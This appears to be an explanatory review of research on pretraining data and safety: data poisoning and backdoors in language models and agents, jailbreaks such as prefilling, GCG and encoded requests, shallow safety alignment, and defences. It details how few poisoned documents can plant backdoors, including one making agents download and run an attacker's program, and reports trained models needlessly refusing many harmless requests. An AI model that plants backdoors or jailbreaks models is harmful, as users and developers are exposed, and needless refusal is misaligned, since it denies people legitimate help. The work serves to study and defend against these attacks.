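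The model trained only on safe text was the least safe base model. With ordinary text generation, the safest base models were those whose interventions began after 20 or 60 percent of pretraining, and the pattern was similar after instruction tuning. With SafeBeam, starting the interventions at the beginning of pretraining worked best, probably because the model had longer to learn what the warning tag meant.

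The best start time after the mathematics fine-tuning is less clear, because the paper's descriptions of it differ. For ordinary generation, it is 20 to 60 percent in the abstract, 0 or 20 percent in the caption of the relevant graph, and roughly 20 percent in the discussion of that graph. Only 20 percent fits all three, so it is the best-supported answer. It remains unclear whether starting at once is better than waiting until 60 percent. With SafeBeam, starting at once was again best.

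A model that starts training on rewritten text later also sees less of it, so timing and quantity change together. Sam and colleagues argue that quantity can't be the whole explanation, because more rewritten text did not consistently make models safer. That is fair, but there could be a best quantity, with too much being as unhelpful as too little. Separating the effects of timing and quantity would take an experiment that varies the start time and holds the amount of rewritten text constant.

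Glarou and Jaggi ran a similar test of suppression, keeping the number of suppression steps the same but starting after 0, 20 or 60 percent of pretraining. Later starts made medical knowledge harder to relearn. In a model with 521 million parameters, though, starting at the beginning of pretraining kept about 85 percent of that benefit and did less damage to biology and general knowledge. The study concerns knowledge rather than refusal, so it doesn't replicate Sam and colleagues' result, but it does show that timing can matter when the amount of suppression stays fixed.

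Timing made no noticeable difference to GCG jailbreaks under ordinary generation. Starting after 20 or 60 percent helped only with SafeBeam.

### Does a model need to understand harm to refuse it?

The safe-only base model in Sam and colleagues' experiment gave the worst result for clean text, possibly because it had never seen anyone decline a request. The models that did better had seen thousands of refusals as well as rewritten accounts of harm. Without a comparison model pretrained on raw web text, the experiment can't show whether the safe-only model did badly because it lacked examples of refusals or because it lacked knowledge of harm.

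Maini and colleagues did include raw web text, and there clean text raised the rate by five points, though that difference is uncertain. Adding refusal examples to the rewritten documents lowered the rate by 8.5 points. The few-shot weakness that O'Brien and colleagues found is better evidence that filtering for toxicity can make a model easier to manipulate, but it doesn't show that a lack of understanding caused the weakness.

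There is good evidence that pretraining can give a model a clearer internal distinction between harmful and harmless text. Li, Chen and colleagues could detect toxicity more accurately from the activations of models whose pretraining data included 4chan posts. Sam and colleagues found that starting the interventions earlier also made safe and harmful text easier to distinguish using the model's activations, especially with warning tags.

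The clearer distinction did not reduce GCG jailbreaks under ordinary generation in either experiment. It helped only when the researchers added steering or SafeBeam, which both use the distinction to change what the model writes. So understanding harm may help a model refuse, but the model also needs training or an added mechanism that makes it stop when it recognises harm.

### Harmful answers learned from harmless text

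Removing every harmful document might still not be enough, because a model can combine harmless facts into a harmful answer. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Beyond Safe Data* using invented medical facts. Some statements went from a compound to its effect, such as "compound B causes breathing trouble". Others went from an effect to a compound that produces it. The team counted only this second kind as dangerous, and only when the effect was harmful, because such statements tell someone how to hurt a person. Statements about a compound's side effects are ordinary medical information.

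Researchers removed all the dangerous statements and pretrained a small, 135-million-parameter model on the rest. After safety tuning, it refused direct requests for a compound that would cause harm. But when the researchers wrote the opening of its reply, it gave a harmful answer 30.6 percent of the time, and after harmless fine-tuning it did so 43.2 percent of the time. The model had apparently learned about harmful effects from the side-effect statements, and had learned from the safe examples how to reverse a statement.

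Rewriting the dangerous statements as warnings did worse than removing them, with rates of 43.0 and 62.0 percent. This seems to conflict with Maini and colleagues' results, but in this artificial world the facts are the danger, and a warning still states them. Rewriting may therefore suit text whose harm lies mainly in its attitude, and filtering text whose harm lies in its information.

Removing every mention of harmful effects brought both rates close to zero but also cut accuracy on legitimate questions from 73 to 54 percent. Some of that loss was unavoidable, because some of the legitimate questions were about side effects, which the model could no longer learn about. The same problem arises in real medicine, because doctors need to know which drugs are dangerous together.

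Li, Tang and colleagues proposed teaching the model to check its own text. They split pretraining documents into segments of up to about 100 words and used a small classifier to insert a verdict of safe or unsafe after each one. After an unsafe verdict, they added the end-of-document token so the model would learn to stop there. They used the same format in post-training. In the artificial world, the two attack rates fell to 7.6 and 2.2 percent, with no loss of accuracy on legitimate questions.

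They then pretrained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens of real web text with these verdicts. It was more robust to GCG and to attacks that supply the start of a reply than either an otherwise similar model without verdicts or the model from Maini and colleagues. The first comparison is more informative because the model from Maini and colleagues also differed in its data and post-training. Versions from 135 million to four billion parameters showed the same benefit.

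Putting the verdicts in pretraining, rather than only in post-training, raised the share of unsafe responses the model identified from 80 to 91 percent, but also slightly increased false alarms. The checking also lasted longer when the researchers fine-tuned the models on harmful answers. Afterward, the model with verdicts throughout training complied with 7 percent of harmful requests, while the ordinary model and the one from Maini and colleagues each complied with more than 75 percent.

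That 7 percent depends on the company that runs the model keeping some control. The researchers mixed a few of the original post-training examples into the fine-tuning data for every model, and changed the prompt format so that their own model would start each reply with a verdict. Without these measures, their model's compliance rose to 79.5 percent after harmful fine-tuning and from 0 to about 21 percent after harmless fine-tuning. The method can protect a model that customers fine-tune through a company's own service, but it offers much less protection once anyone can download the weights.

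## Poisoned pretraining documents that survive later training

Most pretraining text comes from the public web, where anyone can post, so a developer who filters out harmful documents may still train on text an attacker wrote to plant a backdoor. In experiments, a few hundred such documents were enough to plant a simple backdoor, and some backdoors remained after researchers turned the base model into an assistant using only clean data.

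### How a model learns a backdoor

In the earlier example, rhyming verse always follows one rare word in the poisoned documents, so the model learns to write verse after that word. It also learns to write prose from millions of ordinary documents, almost none of which contain the word. The model can fit both kinds of document by writing verse only when the word appears.

The ordinary documents matter because the model learns from them when not to write verse. *SilentCall* (2026), a study of backdoors in agents (models that act through software tools), found that when poisoned examples outnumbered benign ones, the planted behaviour no longer depended on its trigger.

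Later training mostly corrects the mistakes a model makes on its training examples. Clean examples almost never contain a rare cue, so the model doesn't show the planted behaviour during training, and training doesn't directly correct it. If the cue were a common word such as "hello", it would often appear in ordinary conversations without the planted behaviour, and the association would fade. Clean training can still weaken the association with a rare cue indirectly, because all the model's behaviour depends on the same weights.

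In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) taught Pythia 6.9B, an open model, to switch from English to German after a trigger. At first, strings that resembled the trigger sometimes caused the switch too. With more clean pretraining, the model quickly stopped reacting to these lookalikes, but its response to the real trigger faded slowly. Clean training therefore made the backdoor harder to find by accident.

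### The same 250 documents at every size

In their main experiment, Souly and colleagues pretrained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, on 6 to 260 billion tokens. Half of the models were trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for matching data to model size. The others, all with 600 million or 2 billion parameters, used half or twice that ratio. Each corpus contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions, and the team trained every combination with three random seeds.

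The poisoned documents were meant to make the models write gibberish after a trigger. Each one contained a passage of ordinary text, then the trigger, then random tokens. To test the backdoor, the team had the models continue 300 ordinary passages with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the continuations, which measures how unpredictable a text is. An increase of more than 50 with the trigger meant the text was noticeably worse.

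With 250 documents, the increase was more than 200 by the end of training at every model size, even though the largest model had trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. With 100 documents, the attack failed. The backdoor also emerged at a similar point in each run, after the model had trained on a similar number of poisoned documents.

The number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share in other settings too. In the Pythia experiments, the team varied the poisoned share from 0.1 to 5 percent, and the attack's success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. The team also fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to comply with harmful requests after a trigger. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack's success.

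One likely reason is that extra clean text doesn't contradict the backdoor, since it doesn't contain the cue. Souly and colleagues also point out that larger models learn from fewer examples, which could offset any dilution.

### Why a percentage is a poor measure of risk

The poisoned share of a corpus is

poisoned share = (poisoned documents × tokens per document) / tokens in the corpus.

Souly and colleagues' poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contain 420,000 tokens. The table shows how small a share this is in corpora of different sizes, and how many such documents would make up 0.1 percent:

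| Corpus | Share taken up by 250 documents | Documents needed for 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 12 billion tokens (600-million-parameter model) | 0.0035% | about 7,100 |
| 260 billion tokens (13-billion-parameter model) | 0.00016% | about 155,000 |
| 5.9 trillion tokens (the size of Olmo 3's pretraining) | 0.000007% | about 3.5 million |

An attack with 250 poisoned documents worked on both the smallest model and the 13-billion-parameter one. If the attack had needed a fixed percentage of the corpus, the attacker would have had to write 22 times as many documents for the larger model, and larger corpora would be safer. A larger corpus may instead help the attacker, since it draws on more places where someone could plant documents.

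Percentages can make a filter look better than it is. If a filter leaves 0.001 percent of a 5.9-trillion-token corpus poisoned, 59 million poisoned tokens remain, about 140 times as many as in the 250 documents Souly and colleagues used. Nobody has shown that 250 documents would work in a corpus that large, but the low percentage doesn't show that the model is safe.

The percentage does matter for general damage. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, added larger amounts of random poison to pretraining data and measured how much worse the models became at predicting clean text. The relative increase in perplexity was roughly

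C × (poisoned share)^a,

where C and a depend on the model's size and how long it has trained. Random poison probably behaves differently from a backdoor because it affects the same predictions that the clean text trains, so more clean text can dilute it.

### Which backdoors survive post-training

Souly and colleagues' main experiment tested base models, but most people use models that have also been through post-training. Zhang, Rando and colleagues included that step in an earlier study, *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024). They pretrained models with about 600 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1 percent were poisoned, then applied supervised fine-tuning and preference tuning with clean data.

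They tried to plant four behaviours, each in separate models. A trigger was meant to set off three of them: writing gibberish, repeating the private text in a prompt, and complying with harmful requests. The fourth, favouring a certain product or a false claim, needed no trigger. All except compliance with harmful requests survived post-training.

The gibberish backdoor was the strongest and worked on up to 100 percent of prompts. It also survived when only 0.001 percent of the corpus, or one million tokens, was poisoned. That isn't far from the 420,000 tokens in Souly and colleagues' experiment, so a small amount of poisoned data can survive at least this kind of post-training.

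Zhang and colleagues suggest that the jailbreak may have failed because their models weren't capable enough. The trigger did change the models' answers, but often made them incoherent. The jailbreak may also have failed because a base model tends to continue a harmful request with harmful text even without the trigger. Training on the trigger would then teach it little, and later safety tuning would teach it to refuse such requests in general.

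Souly and colleagues showed that post-training on the opposite behaviour can remove a backdoor. After they fine-tuned the poisoned Pythia model to answer German questions in English, the trigger almost never made the model switch to German. A developer who doesn't know what an attacker planted would find it harder to choose the right examples.

### A backdoor that runs commands

A backdoor in an agent could do more harm than one that makes a model produce gibberish, because the agent could damage the computer it works on. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether poisoned web text could plant such a backdoor. They pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1 percent of them poisoned. They then used clean data to train each model as an agent that answers requests with computer commands. The backdoor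 was meant to make the agent issue a command that would download and run a program from the attacker's server.

The team tested two kinds of trigger. The rare-string trigger was a sequence of characters that doesn't occur in ordinary text. The team placed it in a message or log attached to an unrelated task, as an attacker would in a prompt injection. The ordinary-string trigger was any file path containing a certain company's name. An employee might type such a path in a normal request, so the attacker wouldn't need to do anything after the poisoning.

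For each trigger, the team wrote about 1,000 requests and tried each one 32 times. The middle four columns below show the share of requests for which at least one try produced the attacker's command. The last column shows the share of individual tries that did. All figures are averages over three training runs.

| Trigger and model size | After pretraining | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference tuning | After reinforcement learning | Single tries, after reinforcement learning |
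|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary string, 0.6B | 8.0% | 14.2% | 15.4% | 13.1% | 0.7% |
| Ordinary string, 1.7B | 2.9% | 55.9% | 56.0% | 51.9% | 10.9% |
| Ordinary string, 4B | 30.2% | 92.0% | 91.3% | 92.7% | 50.9% |
| Rare string, 0.6B | 0.4% | 3.1% | 3.9% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| Rare string, 1.7B | 1.1% | 6.8% | 6.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| Rare string, 4B | 0.4% | 13.1% | 13.8% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

The success rates for 32 tries are relevant to an attacker who needs only one success among many users, but they overstate how reliably the backdoor works in a single conversation. The successes also cluster on certain requests. In one 4B run, the rare string worked on 4.0 percent of single tries. If every request had the same 4 percent chance, at least one of 32 tries would succeed for about 73 percent of requests, but this happened for only 20 percent.

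Results also varied widely between training runs. With the ordinary string, the final 32-try rate ranged from 24.4 to 83.5 percent for the 1.7B model and from 87.9 to 96.7 percent for the 4B model. The smallest and largest models clearly differ, but three runs are too few to estimate the middle size's rate precisely.

Models trained without poison never issued the attacker's command. On the rare-string tasks, poisoned models issued it in at most 0.06 percent of tries without the trigger. The controls for the ordinary string are weaker. The test requests were about setting up software, where downloading and running a script is natural. Hu and colleagues tested the poisoned models on general command requests without the trigger, but don't report results for the same setup requests with another company's path, so it is unclear how much of the 92.7 percent depends on the company's name.

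### Why the backdoor appeared after fine-tuning

In most runs, the backdoor had little effect until supervised fine-tuning. Hu and colleagues attribute this to the base model's unfamiliarity with the chat format in which it would later receive requests and answer with commands. The model could have learned the link between the trigger and the attacker's command without being able to act on it. After fine-tuning taught the model to answer with commands, it began to produce the attacker's command too.

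The backdoor can sometimes work without the chat format, though. When the team allowed 32 tries, the ordinary-string trigger already worked on 85 percent of requests after pretraining in one 4B run, but on only 1.3 percent in another. A test of the base model may therefore miss a backdoor that becomes obvious later.

Whether the poisoned documents stated the rule or demonstrated it also made a large difference. One set stated it in ordinary prose that looked like manuals, change logs or forum answers. Another set demonstrated it in invented conversations where the user's message contained the trigger and the assistant replied with the command. All the results in the table come from the prose documents. With demonstrations, the 4B model's final rate was only 3.2 percent for the ordinary string and 0.0 percent for the rare string, even with 32 tries.

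Hu and colleagues suggest that a demonstration teaches a way of responding, which clean conversations can overwrite. A stated rule may instead work like a fact that the model can use in many situations and that clean training is unlikely to correct. Similarly, practising polite replies would change how a shop assistant talks to customers, but wouldn't correct a false belief about where the shop keeps its stock.

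The results don't prove this explanation. The conversations imitated 32 public chat formats, but not the one the agents used. The demonstrations barely worked at any stage, so the models may have failed to carry the behaviour over to the new format, rather than learned it and then lost it. Zhang and colleagues' gibberish backdoor also came from conversations in the wrong format, and it survived well. So demonstrations may be enough for simple behaviours but not for issuing an exact command.

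Poisoned prose is also harder to filter out than poisoned conversations. A developer can search web text for suspicious conversations, but a false statement in what looks like a software manual is much harder to spot.

### Comparing the studies

Hu and colleagues' main experiment doesn't show that 250 documents can plant a dangerous command. One-tenth of a percent of 100 billion tokens is 100 million tokens, about 240 times as many as in Souly and colleagues' 250 documents. The behaviours and the amount of later training also differ:

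| Study | Planted behaviour | Poisoned tokens | Later training | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues | Gibberish | 0.42 million | None | Worked at every size |
| Zhang and colleagues | Gibberish | 1 million | Supervised fine-tuning and preference tuning | Survived |
| Hu and colleagues, 4B, rare string | Attacker's command | 0.5 million | Those two stages and reinforcement learning | 1.4% of requests in 32 tries |
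| Hu and colleagues, 4B, rare string | Attacker's command | 100 million | Those two stages and reinforcement learning | 10.5% of requests in 32 tries |

At about half a million tokens, the gibberish backdoor worked reliably in base models, but the command backdoor was barely detectable in finished agents. The 1.4 percent result comes from a single run, and the corresponding rate for single tries was 0.07 percent.

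Hu and colleagues also trained five models, covering all three sizes, with only 250 poisoned documents each. After post-training, none issued the command. The documents were much shorter than those Souly and colleagues used, at about 200 tokens each, and the behaviour was more complicated, so the two results don't contradict each other. But 250 documents is not a general threshold for backdoors.

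It is also unclear whether the command backdoor needs a constant number of poisoned documents. With 50,000 documents and a rare string, the final 32-try rates were 0.6 percent for the 0.6B model, 20.8 percent for the 1.7B model and 0.8 percent for the 4B model, each trained on a corpus suited to its size. Each rate comes from a single run, and runs vary too much for these results to support either a constant number of documents or a constant percentage of the corpus.

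The studies also disagree about model size. Hu and colleagues found that larger models were more vulnerable, while Souly and colleagues found little difference. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) found that larger models kept less of the poisoning's effect after instruction tuning. They planted preferences for one company over another in models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters. The smallest model kept about 40 percent of the effect, while the two largest kept less than 15 percent. These preferences had no trigger, so clean training may have changed them more directly.

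### Getting poisoned text into a corpus

Poisoned documents can affect a model only if they reach the training data. Graf and colleagues estimated the chances for public comments on web pages. They simulated the process on stored pages, to avoid posting anything on real sites. About 3.4 percent of pages had comments, 71.9 percent of the planted comments survived text extraction, and 5.5 percent of those survived filtering. The overall chance was therefore

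0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13 percent.

At that rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 poisoned ones into the corpus. Graf and colleagues say automated posting makes this feasible. But their comments averaged only 37.5 words, so 250 of them contain far less poisoned text than the 250 documents Souly and colleagues used.

Some developers already use a language model to rewrite web text and improve its quality, and this could also help against poisoning. In Graf and colleagues' tests, rewriting removed gibberish attacks but kept about two-thirds of the planted claims about companies. Because rewriting preserves a document's meaning, it may be a weak defence against rules stated in prose.

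### Finding and removing backdoors

Ordinary capability tests are unlikely to reveal a backdoor, so finding one requires searching for it directly. In Hu and colleagues' study, poisoned 4B base models averaged 58.5 percent on general benchmarks, compared with 58.3 percent for a clean model.

Microsoft has built a scanner that tries to extract poisoned examples that a model has memorised, then looks for strings that recur in them. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with fixed-output backdoors and flagged none of 13 clean models. When the planted behaviour was writing insecure code, which differs each time, the scanner found a working trigger in most of the six models. It may miss triggers that vary, such as a whole family of file paths.

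Other scanners have given less conclusive results. In *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, Tanveer (2026) tested one on models whose backdoors came mostly from direct changes to the weights. It correctly labelled four of five backdoored models, but marked the fifth and all 17 clean ones as suspicious. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a method that found phrases close to one model's real trigger, although none set off the backdoor. As in Maloyan's experiments, finding signs of a backdoor was easier than finding its exact trigger.

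A developer can also monitor a model's activations while it runs. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes simple classifiers, called linear probes, that detected a backdoor despite being built without using the trigger or the harmful behaviour. But that backdoor came from fine-tuning, and one planted in pretraining may look different inside the model. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examined a model with a pretraining backdoor that switches its output from English to French. Language probes still classified the model's internal state as English well into its later layers, so a monitor looking for French there would have missed the switch.

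Developers can sometimes remove a backdoor without knowing its trigger. Latent adversarial training disturbs a model's activations to provoke bad behaviour, then trains the model to behave well anyway. *Compositional Threat Analysis* reports that a targeted version removed backdoors better than ordinary safety training in the models tested. For agents, Hu and colleagues recommend checking commands before they run, limiting what the agent can access and asking a person to approve risky actions. These precautions leave the backdoor in place, but can work whatever the trigger is.

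### What remains untested in the largest models

The largest model in Souly and colleagues' experiments had 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens, while leading developers train models on trillions. No one yet knows how many poisoned documents an attacker would need at that scale.

Hu and colleagues expect agents larger than theirs to be at least as vulnerable. The worry is reasonable, but it extrapolates from only three small models, and Graf and colleagues found the opposite trend for planted preferences. Large developers also use much more post-training, and many add a midtraining stage with carefully chosen text, whose effect on backdoors is unknown. The agent experiments planted one fixed command, so they can't show whether poisoned text could teach an agent to adapt an attack to each computer or to hide a different flaw in each program it writes.

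Developers could study some of this safely by planting harmless backdoors in their own large training runs, as Zhang and colleagues proposed. The makers of Apertus, an open model, have begun to do this by putting 50 harmless poisoned conversations into its pretraining data, twice each. They released the conversations so that others can test whether the planted behaviour survives realistic post-training (*Apertus*, 2025).

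## Where safety tuning protects a model and where it stops

Safety tuning uses examples to teach a model to refuse, so it works best on requests that resemble those examples. The model's abilities cover a much wider range of requests because they come from the variety of text in pretraining. For instance, a model may be able to read a request written in an unusual code without having learned to refuse such requests. Even when safety tuning does teach a model to refuse, it may change little more than how the reply begins.

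### Two explanations for jailbreaks

Much of the later research starts from two explanations for why jailbreaks work, which Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt proposed in *Jailbroken* (2023). The first is "competing objectives". Training rewards a model for continuing text plausibly and following instructions as well as for refusing harmful requests, and a jailbreak can make these goals conflict. Suppose a visitor tells the museum chatbot to begin its reply with a cheerful promise to help, then asks for the answer to the treasure hunt. The promise is harmless, so the chatbot writes it. Refusals rarely follow such promises in ordinary text, so the chatbot is now more likely to give the answer.

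The other explanation is "mismatched generalization", where the model's abilities extend to kinds of input that its safety training doesn't cover. If the visitor writes the question in a simple code, the chatbot may decode it and answer, because the refusals it was trained on were all in plain language.

Wei and colleagues used these ideas to design jailbreaks and tested about 30 methods on models from OpenAI and Anthropic, labelling the replies by hand. GPT-4 complied with 3 percent of 32 harmful requests when they were made plainly, and Claude v1.3 complied with none. An attack that combined several methods succeeded on 94 percent of the requests with GPT-4 and 81 percent with Claude v1.3. For every request, at least one of 28 attacks worked on each model.

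Some comparisons support the explanations more directly. Asking GPT-4 to open with enthusiastic agreement worked on 22 percent of the requests, compared with 6 percent for a neutral greeting, though these are only seven and two requests. Encoding the request worked 34 percent of the time on GPT-4 but only 3 percent on the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo, which usually couldn't read the code. A more capable model can have weaknesses that a less capable one lacks.

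Claude v1.3 refused every role-play attack, probably because Anthropic had trained it against them. It even refused a harmless request in the same role-play, but other attacks still worked on it. Wei and colleagues concluded that making models larger wouldn't solve the problem unless safety training kept up with the models' abilities.

They had no access to the models' training data, so this evidence is indirect. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still calls the two explanations a prominent hypothesis. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) reports further support for mismatched generalization, using combinations of attacks that a model can resist separately. Chang and colleagues' experiment with different safety data also fits that explanation, since the jailbreaks whose success changed most were those resembling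 the original safety examples.

### Protection in the first few tokens

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) found in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that safety tuning mainly changes the first few tokens of an answer, which they called "shallow safety alignment". When they sent 330 harmful requests to Llama-2-7B-Chat, 96.1 percent of its replies began with "I cannot" or "I apologize".

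They measured the pattern with the KL divergence, which shows how much two models' predictions for the next token differ. If p is the probability that the safety-tuned model gives a token and q is the base model's probability for the same token, then

KL divergence = sum over all possible tokens of p × ln(p / q).

The result is 0 if the models make identical predictions, and large if the tuned model gives high probability to tokens that the base model gives low probability.

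For example, suppose the answer to the treasure hunt is "The prize is upstairs", and each word is one token. To keep the sums short, suppose that at each point a model can only continue this answer or start to refuse. Both models see the same words so far:

| Next token | Base model continues | Tuned model continues | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The | 90% | 2% | 2.16 |
| prize | 90% | 60% | 0.31 |
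| is | 90% | 85% | 0.01 |
| upstairs | 90% | 90% | 0 |

This profile is shallow because nearly all the difference is at the start. The tuned model gives the whole answer only about 0.9 percent of the time (0.02 × 0.60 × 0.85 × 0.90), so it looks safe in an ordinary test. But if an attacker supplies the first word, the chance of getting the rest rises to 46 percent. If the attacker supplies the first two words, it rises to 77 percent.

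Qi and colleagues found this kind of profile in Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B when they compared the tuned and base versions at each position in harmful answers written by another model. They then supplied the start of a harmful answer, a technique called prefilling. Llama-2-7B-Chat continued with harmful text 42.1 percent of the time after five supplied tokens and 57.0 percent after 40.

The reverse also worked. The Llama 2 base model gave harmful answers to 68.6 percent of the requests. Starting its replies with a refusal phrase lowered the rate to between 2.1 and 16.4 percent, depending on the phrase. A base model has already learned that replies that open with a refusal usually go on refusing, so safety tuning can prevent many harmful answers just by making such openings more likely. This may also help explain why a little further training can undo refusals.

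Jailbreaks can exploit the same weakness without supplying any of the reply. GCG, for instance, usually searches for text that makes the model more likely to begin by agreeing. Sampling many replies at more random settings can also produce one that doesn't begin with a refusal.

### Why later tokens change less

One likely cause is a lack of training examples. Qi and colleagues point out that people don't naturally write demonstrations that begin with harmful instructions and then break off to refuse. Reinforcement learning doesn't supply these examples either, because a model that always refuses from the first word never writes the harmful openings it would need to learn to recover from.

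"Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep" describes an experiment in which Llama-2-7B-Chat was fine-tuned on 256 harmful requests. In half of the training cases, the reply started with up to 100 tokens of a harmful answer before switching to a refusal. After this training, prefilling the reply with five tokens of a harmful answer worked only 2.8 percent of the time, down from 42.1 percent. The success rate of GCG, an attack that searches for text to add to the prompt, fell less, from 36.5 to 18.4 percent on the same test requests, so training a model to refuse partway through an answer doesn't stop every jailbreak. The model's score on a test of general helpfulness fell only slightly.

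In *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) instead blame the way models learn from sequences. Training adds up the prediction errors at every token and adjusts the weights to reduce the total. Early tokens affect every prediction after them, so the weights that produce them receive corrections from many parts of the answer. Later tokens influence fewer predictions and depend on longer contexts, which Bach and colleagues argue weakens the training signal.

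In Llama 3.1 8B, they found that the KL divergence between the tuned and base models fell from about 1.8 early in the answer to about 0.5 later. They then identified tokens that the base model still favoured more than the tuned one did and trained the model to make them less likely. This reduced the success of prefilling in all four models they tested:

| Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 23.0% | 0.5% |
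| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 90.1% | 14.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | 85.9% | 44.3% |
| Qwen 3 8B Instruct | 96.1% | 16.4% |

These results show that the later tokens matter, but they don't establish why safety tuning missed them. Bach and colleagues report differences between the models' predictions, not the strength of the training signal at each position. In the same tests, a version of Qi and colleagues' recovery training cut the success rate of prefilling attacks on Llama 2 to 0.8 percent, almost as low as with the new method. Ordinary training can evidently change later tokens when it includes suitable examples, so a lack of such examples may explain much of the problem.

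The tokens the base model favoured were also mostly punctuation, formatting and common words. A high KL divergence can therefore reflect a change in style as well as safety, and it needs to be read alongside attack results.

### Refusing partway through an answer

Recovery training works less well when the harmful opening is much longer than those in the training examples. *Any-Depth Alignment* (Zhang, Estornell and colleagues, 2025) tested models from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen, DeepSeek and gpt-oss families, as well as Claude Sonnet 4, with openings of up to thousands of tokens. After 500 harmful tokens, an ordinary Gemma 2 9B model refused at most 1.3 percent of the time on any of four sets of requests, while a version with recovery training refused 47 to 61 percent of the time. Claude Sonnet 4 continued to refuse after longer openings than most models did, but its refusal rate fell below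 25 percent after 100 tokens.

The models could still distinguish harmful text from harmless text. A chat model's input contains a marker that opens the assistant's turn, and during safety tuning refusals usually come right after it. When the researchers inserted this marker again in the middle of an answer, a simple classifier using the model's activations at that point could tell harmful answers from harmless ones more than 99.5 percent of the time. Activations at the last word of the answer were much less informative.

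Inserting the marker could also make the model refuse. Every 100 tokens or so, the system makes a temporary copy of the conversation, adds the marker and lets the model write up to 20 more tokens. If the model refuses in those tokens, the system stops the original answer. This method raised Claude Sonnet 4's refusal rate to over 95 percent, even after 500 harmful tokens.

Using the classifier to stop the answer worked even better on open models. The refusal rate stayed close to 100 percent after up to 2,500 harmful tokens, and the average success rate of four kinds of jailbreak prompt fell from over 50 percent to under 3 percent. Neither method changes the weights, so anyone who downloads a model can run it without the extra check.

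As in the experiments with pretraining data, models that recognised harm didn't always refuse. The exact refusal rates are less certain, because for ordinary generation Zhang and colleagues looked for stock refusal phrases in the next 50 tokens. A model that changed the subject without using one would have counted as a failure.

### Deciding before answering

If the start of a reply has so much influence, a developer can train the model to make an explicit safety decision there. In *SHALLOWDEFEND*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained models to assess what the user wants, write down whether to comply or refuse, and only then answer. They wanted to stop attacks that spread a harmful request over several innocent-looking messages.

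The training used reinforcement learning on a mixture of harmful and harmless conversations. In one version, a simple rule rewarded the model if its decision on the last message matched the known type of conversation, so no other model had to judge the reply. The table compares the original models, the same models given only a prompt asking for an assessment and decision, and the trained versions. The last two columns show results from tests that use harmless requests that look dangerous.

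| Model | Safe replies, average of five tests | Safe replies to human-written attacks | Needless refusals, XSTest | Needless refusals, XSB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, original | 59.9% | 38.0% | 10.0% | 30.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, prompt only | 66.3% | 44.3% | 8.0% | 33.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained | 90.4% | 58.5% | 20.4% | 54.4% |
| Qwen 3 8B, original | 46.1% | 22.3% | 7.2% | 15.6% |
| Qwen 3 8B, prompt only | 71.8% | 46.9% | 14.8% | 37.9% |
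| Qwen 3 8B, trained | 93.4% | 75.2% | 26.4% | 56.8% |

Ma and colleagues describe the loss of helpfulness as modest, but both trained models refused more than half of the harmless requests in XSB. The researchers also used attacks written in advance, so the results don't show how the models would cope with an attacker who adapts to their replies.

When the researchers kept the assessment but removed the written decision, the Llama model became less safe than the original against human-written attacks. Training changed the model's predictions throughout the assessment and most strongly around the decision, but the change, measured by KL divergence, faded during the reply. The protection therefore still depends on a short stretch of text, which now comes after some reasoning. Overwriting the decision could make the reply safer or less safe, so an attacker who can write the start of the model's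 output might still target the decision.

Other training spreads the change further through the response. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) describes a method that trains models to reason about safety. On harmful requests, the trained model's KL divergence from the original stayed high through both the reasoning and the final answer, while on general tasks it stayed low.

### Training on disguised requests

Developers can also train a model to ignore jailbreaks that disguise a harmful request. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) paired plain requests with versions wrapped in jailbreaks. For each model, they kept the 830 to 1,330 pairs where it refused the plain request but answered the disguised one, then trained it to treat both versions alike.

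Researchers have compared two ways of training a model to treat a disguised request like the plain version. Output training uses the model's own reply to the plain request as the correct reply to the disguised one. Activation training makes the model's activations on the two prompts similar by reducing the average squared difference between them over the final tokens the prompts share. It doesn't train on any replies.

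They tested both on four Gemma models and Gemini 2.5 Flash. On one set of harmful requests, output training cut the success of jailbreaks against Gemini from 67.8 to 2.9 percent. The average results over two sets of harmful requests and two sets of harmless ones show the trade-off:

| Training for Gemini 2.5 Flash | Jailbreaks that worked | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Output training | 5.7% | 75.5% |
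| Activation training | 38.1% | 88.3% |
| Both together | 6.6% | 75.7% |

After output training, Gemini refused about a quarter of 191 harmless prompts. The prompts were chosen because they look harmful, so ordinary users would probably see fewer needless refusals. Irpan and colleagues expect that adding similar prompts to the training data would help, but they didn't test this.

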